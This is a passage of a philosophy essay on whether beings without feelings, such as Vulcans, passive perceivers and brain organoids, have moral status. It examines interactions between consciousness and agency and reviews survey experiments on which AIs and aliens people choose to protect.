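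The natural reply is that Constanze matters because she has the capacity for good and bad experiences. Van der Deijl objects that this requirement is too strict on one reading of "capacity" and too lax on another. If moral status requires an immediate capacity for welfare, Constanze has no moral status. Someone who knows no Mandarin has a remote capacity to speak it, because they could learn. If a remote capacity for welfare is enough, then a frozen embryo has moral status, and so does an unconscious AI system that engineers might one day make conscious.

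We could say instead that Constanze's brain still contains the parts that produce good and bad feelings. Van der Deijl answers with the hypothetical case of a patient called El, who must stay conscious during surgery. Her surgeons could either use a drug to switch off the brain centres responsible for feeling temporarily, or take those centres out and put them back afterwards. El's experience would be the same either way, so Van der Deijl finds it implausible that she would keep her moral status if the centres were switched off but lose it if they were taken out.

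These are good objections to basing moral status on capacities, but Constanze and El don't closely resemble the organoid. We naturally imagine them as women with memories, opinions and people close to them, and van der Deijl stipulates only that their experience is neutral. Someone born with Constanze's condition would lack her happier past but would still have a human body and, presumably, thoughts like hers.

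Applying the argument to Lee's creature requires imagining a therapy that turns its slight brightness into a life of friendship, music and work. The creature has no memories, beliefs or character to carry into that life, so the therapy seems to create someone new in the same body rather than benefit the creature. If so, choosing the therapy over the robot's module no longer looks like a matter of fairness. The argument therefore works best for Neutrals with enough of a mind to survive the improvement, such as a Vulcan or perhaps a thinking Blob.

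Lee has also come to defend a view like van der Deijl's. In *Consciousness Makes Things Matter*, Lee (2025) argues that to be a welfare subject just is to be conscious, that any positive degree of consciousness is enough, and that this includes subjects whose welfare could never be anything but zero. This is consistent with his verdict on the brightness creature, since he can say that its experience isn't good for it but that it is still the kind of thing that has a welfare level. Since he accepts that welfare subjects have moral status, his theory implies that the brightness creature has moral status.

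The disagreement is partly about words. Smithies uses "welfare subject" for a being that can possess welfare goods or bads, while Lee uses it for anything that has a welfare level. A creature whose welfare level can only be zero could therefore be a welfare subject in Lee's sense but not in Smithies's. They also disagree about whether always having a level of zero differs in any important way from having no level.

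Even if a being's welfare is the total of the good and bad things in its life, we can't conclude from that whether a Neutral has zero welfare or no welfare level at all. A Neutral has nothing to add up, and mathematicians treat a sum with no terms as 0, but a houseplant would get the same total. We need a further reason to say that the Neutral's welfare level is zero and the houseplant has none.

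Lee offers a test based on questions that seem sensible about conscious beings but silly about other things, such as whether you are doing better or worse than McDonald's. The brightness creature is a borderline case by this test. It makes sense to say that an hour of slight brightness would be better than an hour of toothache. But it also makes sense to say that you would rather be a stone than be in agony, and this doesn't give stones a welfare level.

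Even if zero is a genuine level of welfare, having it gives a passive perceiver little protection. Like an untreatable Vulcan, an organoid that no therapy can help loses no welfare by dying. Van der Deijl can accept this, because in his sense a being with moral status needn't have a right to life. However, the verdict about Vulcans was that killing one is about as bad as killing a human. If the Vulcan's welfare is also fixed at zero, we need some other difference between it and the organoid to explain why killing the Vulcan seems so much worse.

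## How contrast cases and survey experiments separate the factors

A Vulcan and an organoid differ in several ways at once, because the organoid lacks goals, conscious thought and a familiar body. Comparing them therefore can't show which difference matters. To separate consciousness from agency, we can compare four cases without affect: one with both consciousness and agency, one with only consciousness, one with only agency, and one with neither.

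### Four beings without feelings

Suppose "agency" means having goals and reasoning about how to reach them, and suppose there are four beings that can't feel anything good or bad. One has both consciousness and agency, one has only consciousness, one has only agency, and one has neither.

| | Agency | No agency |
|---|---|---|
| Conscious | Vulcan | Passive perceiver |
| Not conscious | Z-Vulcan | Plant |

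Suppose we could score each being's moral status from 0 (none) to 100 (full). The four views predict different patterns of scores. The numbers below are invented to illustrate those patterns.

| View | Vulcan | Z-Vulcan | Passive perceiver | Plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness sentientism | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Motivational sentientism | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agency view | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
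| Affective sentientism | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agency row describes someone who thinks only agency counts. Shepherd's broader category, non-necessitarianism, also includes people who think some forms of consciousness are enough for moral status. They might score the passive perceiver above 0.

A high score for the Vulcan counts against affective sentientism but fits the other three views equally well. We need the scores for the other beings to choose among those three.

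| Comparison | What changes | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan and plant | Consciousness and agency | A being without affect can matter |
| Passive perceiver and plant | Consciousness | Consciousness is enough by itself |
| Z-Vulcan and plant | Agency | Agency is enough without consciousness |
| Vulcan and Z-Vulcan | Consciousness | Consciousness makes a difference to an agent |
| Vulcan and passive perceiver | Agency and conscious thought | Something besides bare experience makes a difference |

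Two participants in the online discussion *would you kill a vulcan to save a shrimp* compared their own intuitions about a Vulcan and its unconscious twin, a zombie. One would feel bad about lying to a Vulcan or trampling on its plans, but expected to feel just as bad if it were a zombie. The other thought that turning a Vulcan into a zombie would make no moral difference, and contrasted Vulcans with beings that have feelings. Chalmers, by contrast, ranks a Vulcan above a zombie in his trolley cases.

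The last comparison in the table isolates a single factor less well than the others, because a passive perceiver lacks both conscious thought and goals. On Chalmers's two-level view, the passive perceiver might score 20 and the Vulcan 100 because the Vulcan thinks consciously, regardless of its goals. Separating the effects of conscious thought and goals requires a fifth being that thinks consciously but has no goals, such as the most extreme of Chalmers's pure thinkers.

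### Factors that count only together

Many readers will score the passive perceiver near 0, but consciousness could still contribute to the Vulcan's moral status. It might matter only in combination with goals and reasoning, just as light helps a cutting grow only if the cutting also has water.

Kagan (1988) criticised the assumption behind this kind of mistake in *The additive fallacy*. Philosophers often test whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. If they reach the same verdict on both cases, they conclude that the factor is morally irrelevant, and if the verdicts differ, they expect the factor to make the same difference elsewhere. Kagan calls these "contrast arguments", according to *The Significance of Value Additivity*. They are reliable only if each factor adds a fixed amount to the total, whatever other factors are present.

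We can write the alternative as a formula. Let C be 1 if a being is conscious and 0 if it isn't, and let G be 1 if it has goals and reasoning and 0 if it doesn't. Then

score = b + cC + gG + iCG.

Here b is the score of a being with neither trait, c is what consciousness adds by itself, and g is what agency adds by itself. The last term, i, is the interaction, which counts only when both traits are present. The additive assumption is that i is 0.

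Suppose the correct scores are 0 for the plant, 5 for the passive perceiver, 10 for the Z-Vulcan and 90 for the Vulcan. Adding the separate contributions would give the Vulcan 5 + 10 = 15, so i is the remaining 75. Consciousness adds 5 points when we compare the passive perceiver with the plant but 80 when we compare the Vulcan with the Z-Vulcan, so neither result can be applied to the other pair.

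An interaction can also be negative. If consciousness and agency were each enough for a score of 90 and having both added nothing, the Vulcan, the Z-Vulcan and the passive perceiver would all score 90. Turning a Vulcan into a zombie would then make no difference to its score. So even if the participants in the online discussion are right that zombies and Vulcans matter equally, consciousness could still be enough for moral status without agency.

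In 1903, G. E. Moore warned against assuming that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts. He called wholes whose value differs from that sum organic unities. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the everyday examples of a football team of mediocre players who beat a team of brilliant individuals by coordinating well, and of a knife and fork, which are much more useful together than either is alone. According to Shepherd, Moore thought that a beautiful thing and a conscious experience each have some value, but that consciousness of a beautiful thing has much more.

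On Moore's account, the extra 75 points come from the combination of consciousness and agency. On another account, consciousness changes how much agency is worth. This is somewhat like Mogensen's picture of an enabling condition, in which a train's running makes a ticket worth having. Agency would then be worth 10 points in a Z-Vulcan and 85 in a Vulcan, whose total would still be 5 + 85 = 90. The four scores fit both accounts, and on either one, a philosopher who looks only at passive perceivers will underestimate how much consciousness matters.

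### Is the combined view ad hoc?

Shepherd, who finds it ad hoc to say that consciousness and agency count only together, thinks the idea "would take some creativity to develop".

This complaint is reasonable because the formula has four adjustable numbers and there are four beings to score, so we can choose b, c, g and i to reproduce any verdicts. Someone who wants to protect the Vulcan and exclude the other three only has to make i large. So the combined view's ability to fit those verdicts is no evidence for it.

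An independent reason would explain why each trait does so little without the other, and it would also have consequences for beings outside the table. Suppose surgeons implant the organoid with vivid visual experiences under the scalp of a Z-Vulcan who is mapping an archipelago, but don't connect it to anything. One body now contains both consciousness and agency, but it would be very strange if this raised the score from 15 to 90. There seem to be two beings in the body, each with the same status as before. Defenders of the combined view must therefore require some connection between the Z-Vulcan's goals and the experience, and explain what that connection is.

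Roelofs and Chalmers have each suggested a connection between experience and goals that could explain the four cases. On Roelofs's account, the goals have to appear in experience, so the implant would make no difference. On Chalmers's account, it might be enough that the same subject has the experience and the goals. The two accounts have different implications for a fifth case, the Vulcan whose goals are all unconscious. This is a good sign, because an explanation made up to fit the first four cases would have no implications for another.

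Shepherd once defended a combined view, though about affect rather than agency. In 2018 he held that a mental state is valuable in itself only if it is conscious and has an affective aspect, because consciousness makes a mental event present to the subject. On this view, neither an unconscious fear nor a conscious experience of slight brightness is valuable in itself. So a view isn't suspect in general just because it says two factors count only together.

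Someone could adapt this reason to argue that a Vulcan's goals matter because they are present to the Vulcan. But this faces the same difficulty as Birch's proposal about registering success and failure. Unlike a fear, a goal that is present to a Vulcan doesn't feel good or bad. In his later paper, Shepherd allows that a defender of consciousness could require both acquaintance and further cognitive capacities, but he leaves the details to others.

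Mogensen's suggestion that autonomy requires consciousness has independent support from his argument about perception and justified belief, which doesn't mention Vulcans. If he is right, a Z-Vulcan has no autonomy, however well it plans. There would then be no cases of autonomy without consciousness, but that wouldn't show that the two matter only together.

Mogensen also gives a reason to doubt that one score is enough. He separates a morality of humanity, which protects beings that have welfare, from a morality of respect, which protects autonomous beings. Many animals are plausibly protected only by the morality of humanity. If a Vulcan is protected only by the morality of respect, it might score 90 for how strongly we should avoid interfering with it and 0 for how strongly we should try to improve its life.

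### How people divide up the mind

Psychologists have studied which traits make ordinary people want to protect a being, but most of this research divides the mind differently than philosophers do in this debate.

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) reported online surveys in which people compared the mental capacities of thirteen characters. According to *Moral typecasting* (Gray and Wegner, 2009), these included a five-year-old girl, a frog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, a robot, God and the respondent. People compared the characters in pairs on 18 mental qualities, such as the ability to feel hunger. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together.

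The mental capacities fell into two groups, called Experience and Agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and rage, and Agency included self-control. The two groups predicted different moral judgments, but both were related to how much people valued a mind.

The survey's result is often taken as evidence that people care about consciousness, but consciousness fell into the same group as pleasure and pain, so the survey cannot show which of them people care about. None of the thirteen characters was a Vulcan, who would score high on consciousness but low on pleasure.

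Desire also fell under Experience. This is only weak support for Smithies's view that desire depends on feeling. Nearly every familiar creature that wants things also has feelings, so the method would group the two together even if desire did not depend on feeling.

In *The Two Sources of Moral Standing*, Sytsma and Machery (2012) argue from a series of experiments that ordinary judgments of moral standing depend on two independent cues. They also call these cues Experience and Agency, but define Experience as the capacity to feel pain and pleasure and Agency as complexity of cognition and lifestyle. They found, for example, that people thought it more wrong to harm extraterrestrials that were more intelligent. Theriault and Young (2014) contrast this work with earlier research, which had tied moral standing almost entirely to Experience.

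If Sytsma and Machery are right, people respond to sophisticated thought and a complex way of life as well as to feeling. The usual Vulcan has plenty of both kinds of sophistication, so the charge of confounding is psychologically plausible. But by Experience they mean what philosophers call affect. A being with no Experience and a great deal of Agency could be either a Vulcan or a Z-Vulcan, depending on whether the reader imagines it as conscious. An effect of Agency alone therefore cannot show whether consciousness makes a difference to an agent that feels nothing.

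Recent evidence suggests that feeling is a stronger cue than agency. *The Relation Between Attributions of Mental Capacities and Moral Standing* (2026) covers 1,255 people aged 18 to 74 in Brazil, Nigeria, Italy, Saudi Arabia, India and the Philippines. In every country, the moral standing people gave an entity was most strongly related to how much they thought it could feel pleasure and pain. This is a correlation, and agency may still have a weaker effect. The finding also doesn't show that people consider feeling necessary, since they might still give some moral standing to an entity they thought couldn't feel.

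### Which AIs people would protect

Traits that usually occur together are hard to separate in surveys about familiar entities. Researchers can avoid this problem by describing invented beings with randomly chosen traits, as Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) did for artificial intelligences in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most*.

They recruited 1,163 people in the United States through the online platform Prolific. Each person saw 13 pairs of artificial beings and chose which one it would be more morally wrong to harm. The descriptions used seven of eleven possible features, and the computer randomly set the level of each (for example, "not at all", "somewhat" or "to a great extent"). In total, people evaluated 30,238 descriptions.

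All eleven features made a difference. The table shows how much the chance that people chose a being increased when it had a feature to a great extent rather than not at all, with two exceptions. The figure for the body compares a human-like body with no body, and the figure for intelligence compares "to a great extent" with "somewhat".

| Feature | Increase in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments | 23.7 |
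| Expresses emotions | 22.1 |
| Recognises emotions | 18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans | 17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | 15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage | 12.2 |
| Communicates in human language | 11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously | 10.6 |
| Runs a complex program | 9.1 |
| Uses intelligence to achieve goals | 8.4 |

The remaining feature was the being's purpose. People were 8 to 12 points less likely to choose a being built for business, entertainment or scientific experiments than one built for companionship.

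These results suggest that readers may be protecting Vulcans partly because Vulcans are good, a confound that philosophers have mostly overlooked. Chalmers's Vulcans want to help those around them, and DeGrazia's angels do things because they are right. Ladak and colleagues found larger effects for moral judgment and cooperation than for autonomy. The participant in the online discussion who would feel bad about trampling on a Vulcan's plans added the condition that the Vulcan had made some effort not to trample on theirs. A survey could help test for this confound by asking about killing a Vulcan whose only goal would harm others, such as cornering the market in insulin.

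A human-like body also made more difference than autonomy. In a follow-up, the researchers asked 20 new participants to explain their choices, and almost half mentioned features that made a being seem more human. Readers who picture a Vulcan as a person with a calm face may be responding to its human appearance.

We can learn less about consciousness from the experiment, because the researchers never varied it. Since some people think AIs cannot have feelings, the researchers described only functions and behaviour, such as expressing emotions. A participant could take expressed emotions as a sign of real feeling or as a performance. The researchers also left out "having goals", which people often count as part of intelligence. Participants had to choose one being from each pair, so even someone who thought neither mattered would have contributed to the results.

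Each figure in the table is also an average over many combinations of the other features. In the invented scores above, consciousness adds 5 points for a being without agency and 80 for a being with it, so its average effect is 42.5, which is wrong for both. For the same reason, we can't work out how people would treat a Vulcan by adding the points for its morals, speech and body and leaving out the points for emotion.

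Earlier experiments with robots and aliens give mixed results on whether the ability to think affects moral consideration. Ladak and colleagues report that in one by Lee and others (not the philosopher Andrew Lee), people gave more moral consideration to robots that could feel, but the ability to think and reflect had no effect. This is hard to reconcile with the results for aliens, unless people take intelligence as a sign of an inner life in a living creature but not in a machine.

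### Aliens in a fire

Mazor, Risoli and colleagues came closer to varying consciousness in *Behavioural Markers of Consciousness Shape Moral Status Judgments*. In three experiments, they told 652 English-speaking adults about pairs of alien species that differed in small ways. In one pair, only one species could tell apart very similar shades of red. In the scenario, a fire then broke out, and each participant had to choose which of two groups to save.

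One group always contained ten aliens with the trait, and the other contained aliens without it. If a participant saved the group with the trait, the next participant saw one more alien in the other group; otherwise, they saw one fewer. Over many participants, the size of the second group settles around the point where people value the two groups equally.

In the second experiment, which had 212 participants, ten aliens that could tell similar shades apart counted for about as much as 16.2 that couldn't. The number was 14.6 for learning to connect a light with a treat that came a second later. It was 12.6 for recognising oneself in a mirror, although one chain of participants gave 13.6 and the other 11.5. For hiding when caught stealing, which researchers often treat as a sign of self-awareness, it was 9.7, so hiding gave the aliens no extra protection. A preregistered third experiment with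 390 people gave a similar pattern.

Participants also rated how conscious each species was. For the six traits unrelated to self-awareness, each trait's effect on these ratings closely matched its effect on rescue decisions, with a correlation of 0.99 in each of the last two experiments. But mirror recognition and hiding raised the ratings much more than they raised the aliens' chances of rescue. Hiding may have made the aliens seem devious, which would fit with how much cooperation mattered to Ladak's participants.

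Better colour vision counted for a surprising amount, given that Shepherd finds nothing morally important in an organoid with rich vision, but the two results are compatible if perception matters more in some beings than in others. The organoid only sees, while the aliens look for food, learn and make choices. Colour discrimination is also a skill that a Z-Vulcan could have.

None of these aliens was a Vulcan. Even in the first experiment, which included a pair of species that differed in emotional complexity, both species had good and bad moods, liked sweet berries and disliked the cold. The researchers also did not define "conscious", so that participants would use their own understanding of the word, which may be very broad. *The Moral Cognition/Consciousness Connection* (Phelan and Waytz, 2012) uses "consciousness" to cover joy and pain, the appreciation of colours and awareness of one's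 own mental states. A participant who thought an alien was conscious could have had any of these in mind.

We also can't conclude that beliefs about consciousness caused the rescue decisions. People who saved the aliens with human-like biology tended to rate them as more conscious, but they might have raised the rating to justify their choice. In a separate experiment, also preregistered, Mazor and colleagues found no evidence that beliefs about consciousness explain why people favour human-like biology.

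The ratings also show how hard it would be to test Z-Vulcans. In the first experiment, the average rating was about 76 out of 100, and even the species without the trait in question averaged about 73. People who read that a creature learns and solves problems seem to assume it is conscious unless they have a strong reason not to.

### Separating consciousness from feeling and thought

Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik (2026) addressed this question most directly in *The perceived role of consciousness in moral status attributions*. They asked whether people consider consciousness necessary or sufficient for moral status, and whether its contribution can be distinguished from those of valence and cognition. According to their data explorer, *Minds Matter*, 1,143 of the 1,493 respondents took the main survey, some for pay and some as volunteers, and the other 350 took a follow-up that replicated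 key findings. The researchers combined moral dilemmas with questions about particular entities and direct questions about consciousness and moral status.

Respondents who thought an entity was conscious were much more likely to give it moral status. But respondents also gave moral status to some entities without consciousness and denied it to some conscious ones.

This counts against the idea that ordinary people are consciousness sentientists, but it doesn't follow that they hold the agency view. Someone might give moral status to an unconscious entity because it is alive, was once a person or is irreplaceable, and none of these reasons would justify doing the same for a Z-Vulcan. The overall result also doesn't show how people respond to a being that is conscious but feels nothing good or bad, or whether they can believe such a being exists.

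Hirschhorn and colleagues also found that respondents fell into distinct groups with different patterns of decisions, and that people's backgrounds predicted their group. Averaging across such groups can mislead. Suppose half of a sample are consciousness sentientists, who score the Vulcan, Z-Vulcan, passive perceiver and plant at 100, 0, 100 and 0, and half hold the agency view, with scores of 100, 100, 0 and 0. The averages are 100, 50, 50 and 0, the same as if everyone added 50 points for consciousness and 50 for agency, which nobody in the sample does.

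### A survey that would fill all four cells

A better test would keep the bodies and histories of the four beings as similar as possible. Imagine four species of reef animal that look alike and live equally long. Two spend years working out a calendar of the tides, which they signal to each other with flashes of light. The other two stay fixed to the rock and pursue no goals. In each pair, one species is conscious and the other isn't, and none can feel pleasure, pain, boredom, satisfaction or any other emotion. No species is friendlier to humans than the others.

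Researchers would then have to check what participants had imagined. They could ask whether each animal might be disappointed if a storm destroyed its calendar, and whether there is anything it is like for the animal to see the light. Participants who say the Vulcan would be a little disappointed have imagined an animal with emotions, so their answers don't show how they would judge a Vulcan. But excluding them would be risky, since the people who can accept the description may be unusual, perhaps because they have studied philosophy. It would be better to report the results for both groups.

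The questions should separate harm to the animal from other reasons for leaving it alone. Researchers might ask participants whether destroying the animal would wrong it if nobody else would ever know or care, and whether they would give up something to help it finish its calendar. If Mogensen is right about the two moralities, people could answer the two questions very differently for the same animal. Adding a fifth species with ordinary feelings would show whether the scale has room for higher scores. If people give nearly every species the maximum, the scale could hide an interaction.

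The researchers would find the interaction by subtracting the Z-Vulcan's score from the Vulcan's and the plant-like animal's from the passive perceiver's, then comparing the two differences. This takes more people than comparing two species does. Suppose scores typically vary by 25 points from person to person and 100 different people judge each species. The standard error, a measure of how far chance can shift a result, is 25 × √(2/100), or about 3.5 points, for the difference between two species. For the interaction, which involves four species, it is 25 × √(4/100), or 5 points. Reducing that to 3.5 points would take 200 people for each species.

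Even this design would not separate conscious thought from agency. The conscious calendar-makers both think and try to work things out, while the conscious animals on the rock only see. The researchers would eventually need another species that sits on its rock and has conscious thoughts about the tides without trying to work anything out.

### From survey answers to moral status

Survey answers matter to this debate because much of it rests on intuitions about cases. Chalmers reports polls on the zombie trolley problem. His argument would be weaker if few people shared his judgment about Vulcans, or if most stopped sharing it once they really imagined a being with no feelings.

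However, people's willingness to protect something is an imperfect guide to its moral status. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people find AIs threatening and therefore extend moral consideration to them only if they show good intentions. That may be a sensible way to treat a possible threat, but few people would say that a rude, uncooperative human has less moral status than a helpful one. Answers that depend heavily on cooperation therefore probably reflect something besides moral status.

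Finding the cause of a verdict doesn't show that the verdict is mistaken. If an experiment proved that people protect Vulcans because of their plans, consciousness sentientists would lose a piece of evidence, but a defender of the agency view would reply that people are responding to what matters. We discount the effect of a human-like body because we already agree that body shape is morally irrelevant, but we don't agree on whether plans are.

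These influences may also shape philosophers' intuitions. Sytsma and Machery propose that philosophy has two traditions about moral standing, one based on feeling and the other on sophisticated thought, because ordinary moral judgment relies on the same two cues. If so, philosophers who disagree about whether Vulcans matter may each be confident because they are following different cues. Neither side can use this explanation to dismiss the other, since it applies equally to both.

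The groups that Hirschhorn and colleagues found raise a similar problem for settling the matter by a vote. The researchers conclude that moral decisions depend on the person judging as well as on the entity. If a being's moral status depends only on facts about the being, people who disagree about it can't all be right, and counting them won't show which group is wrong.
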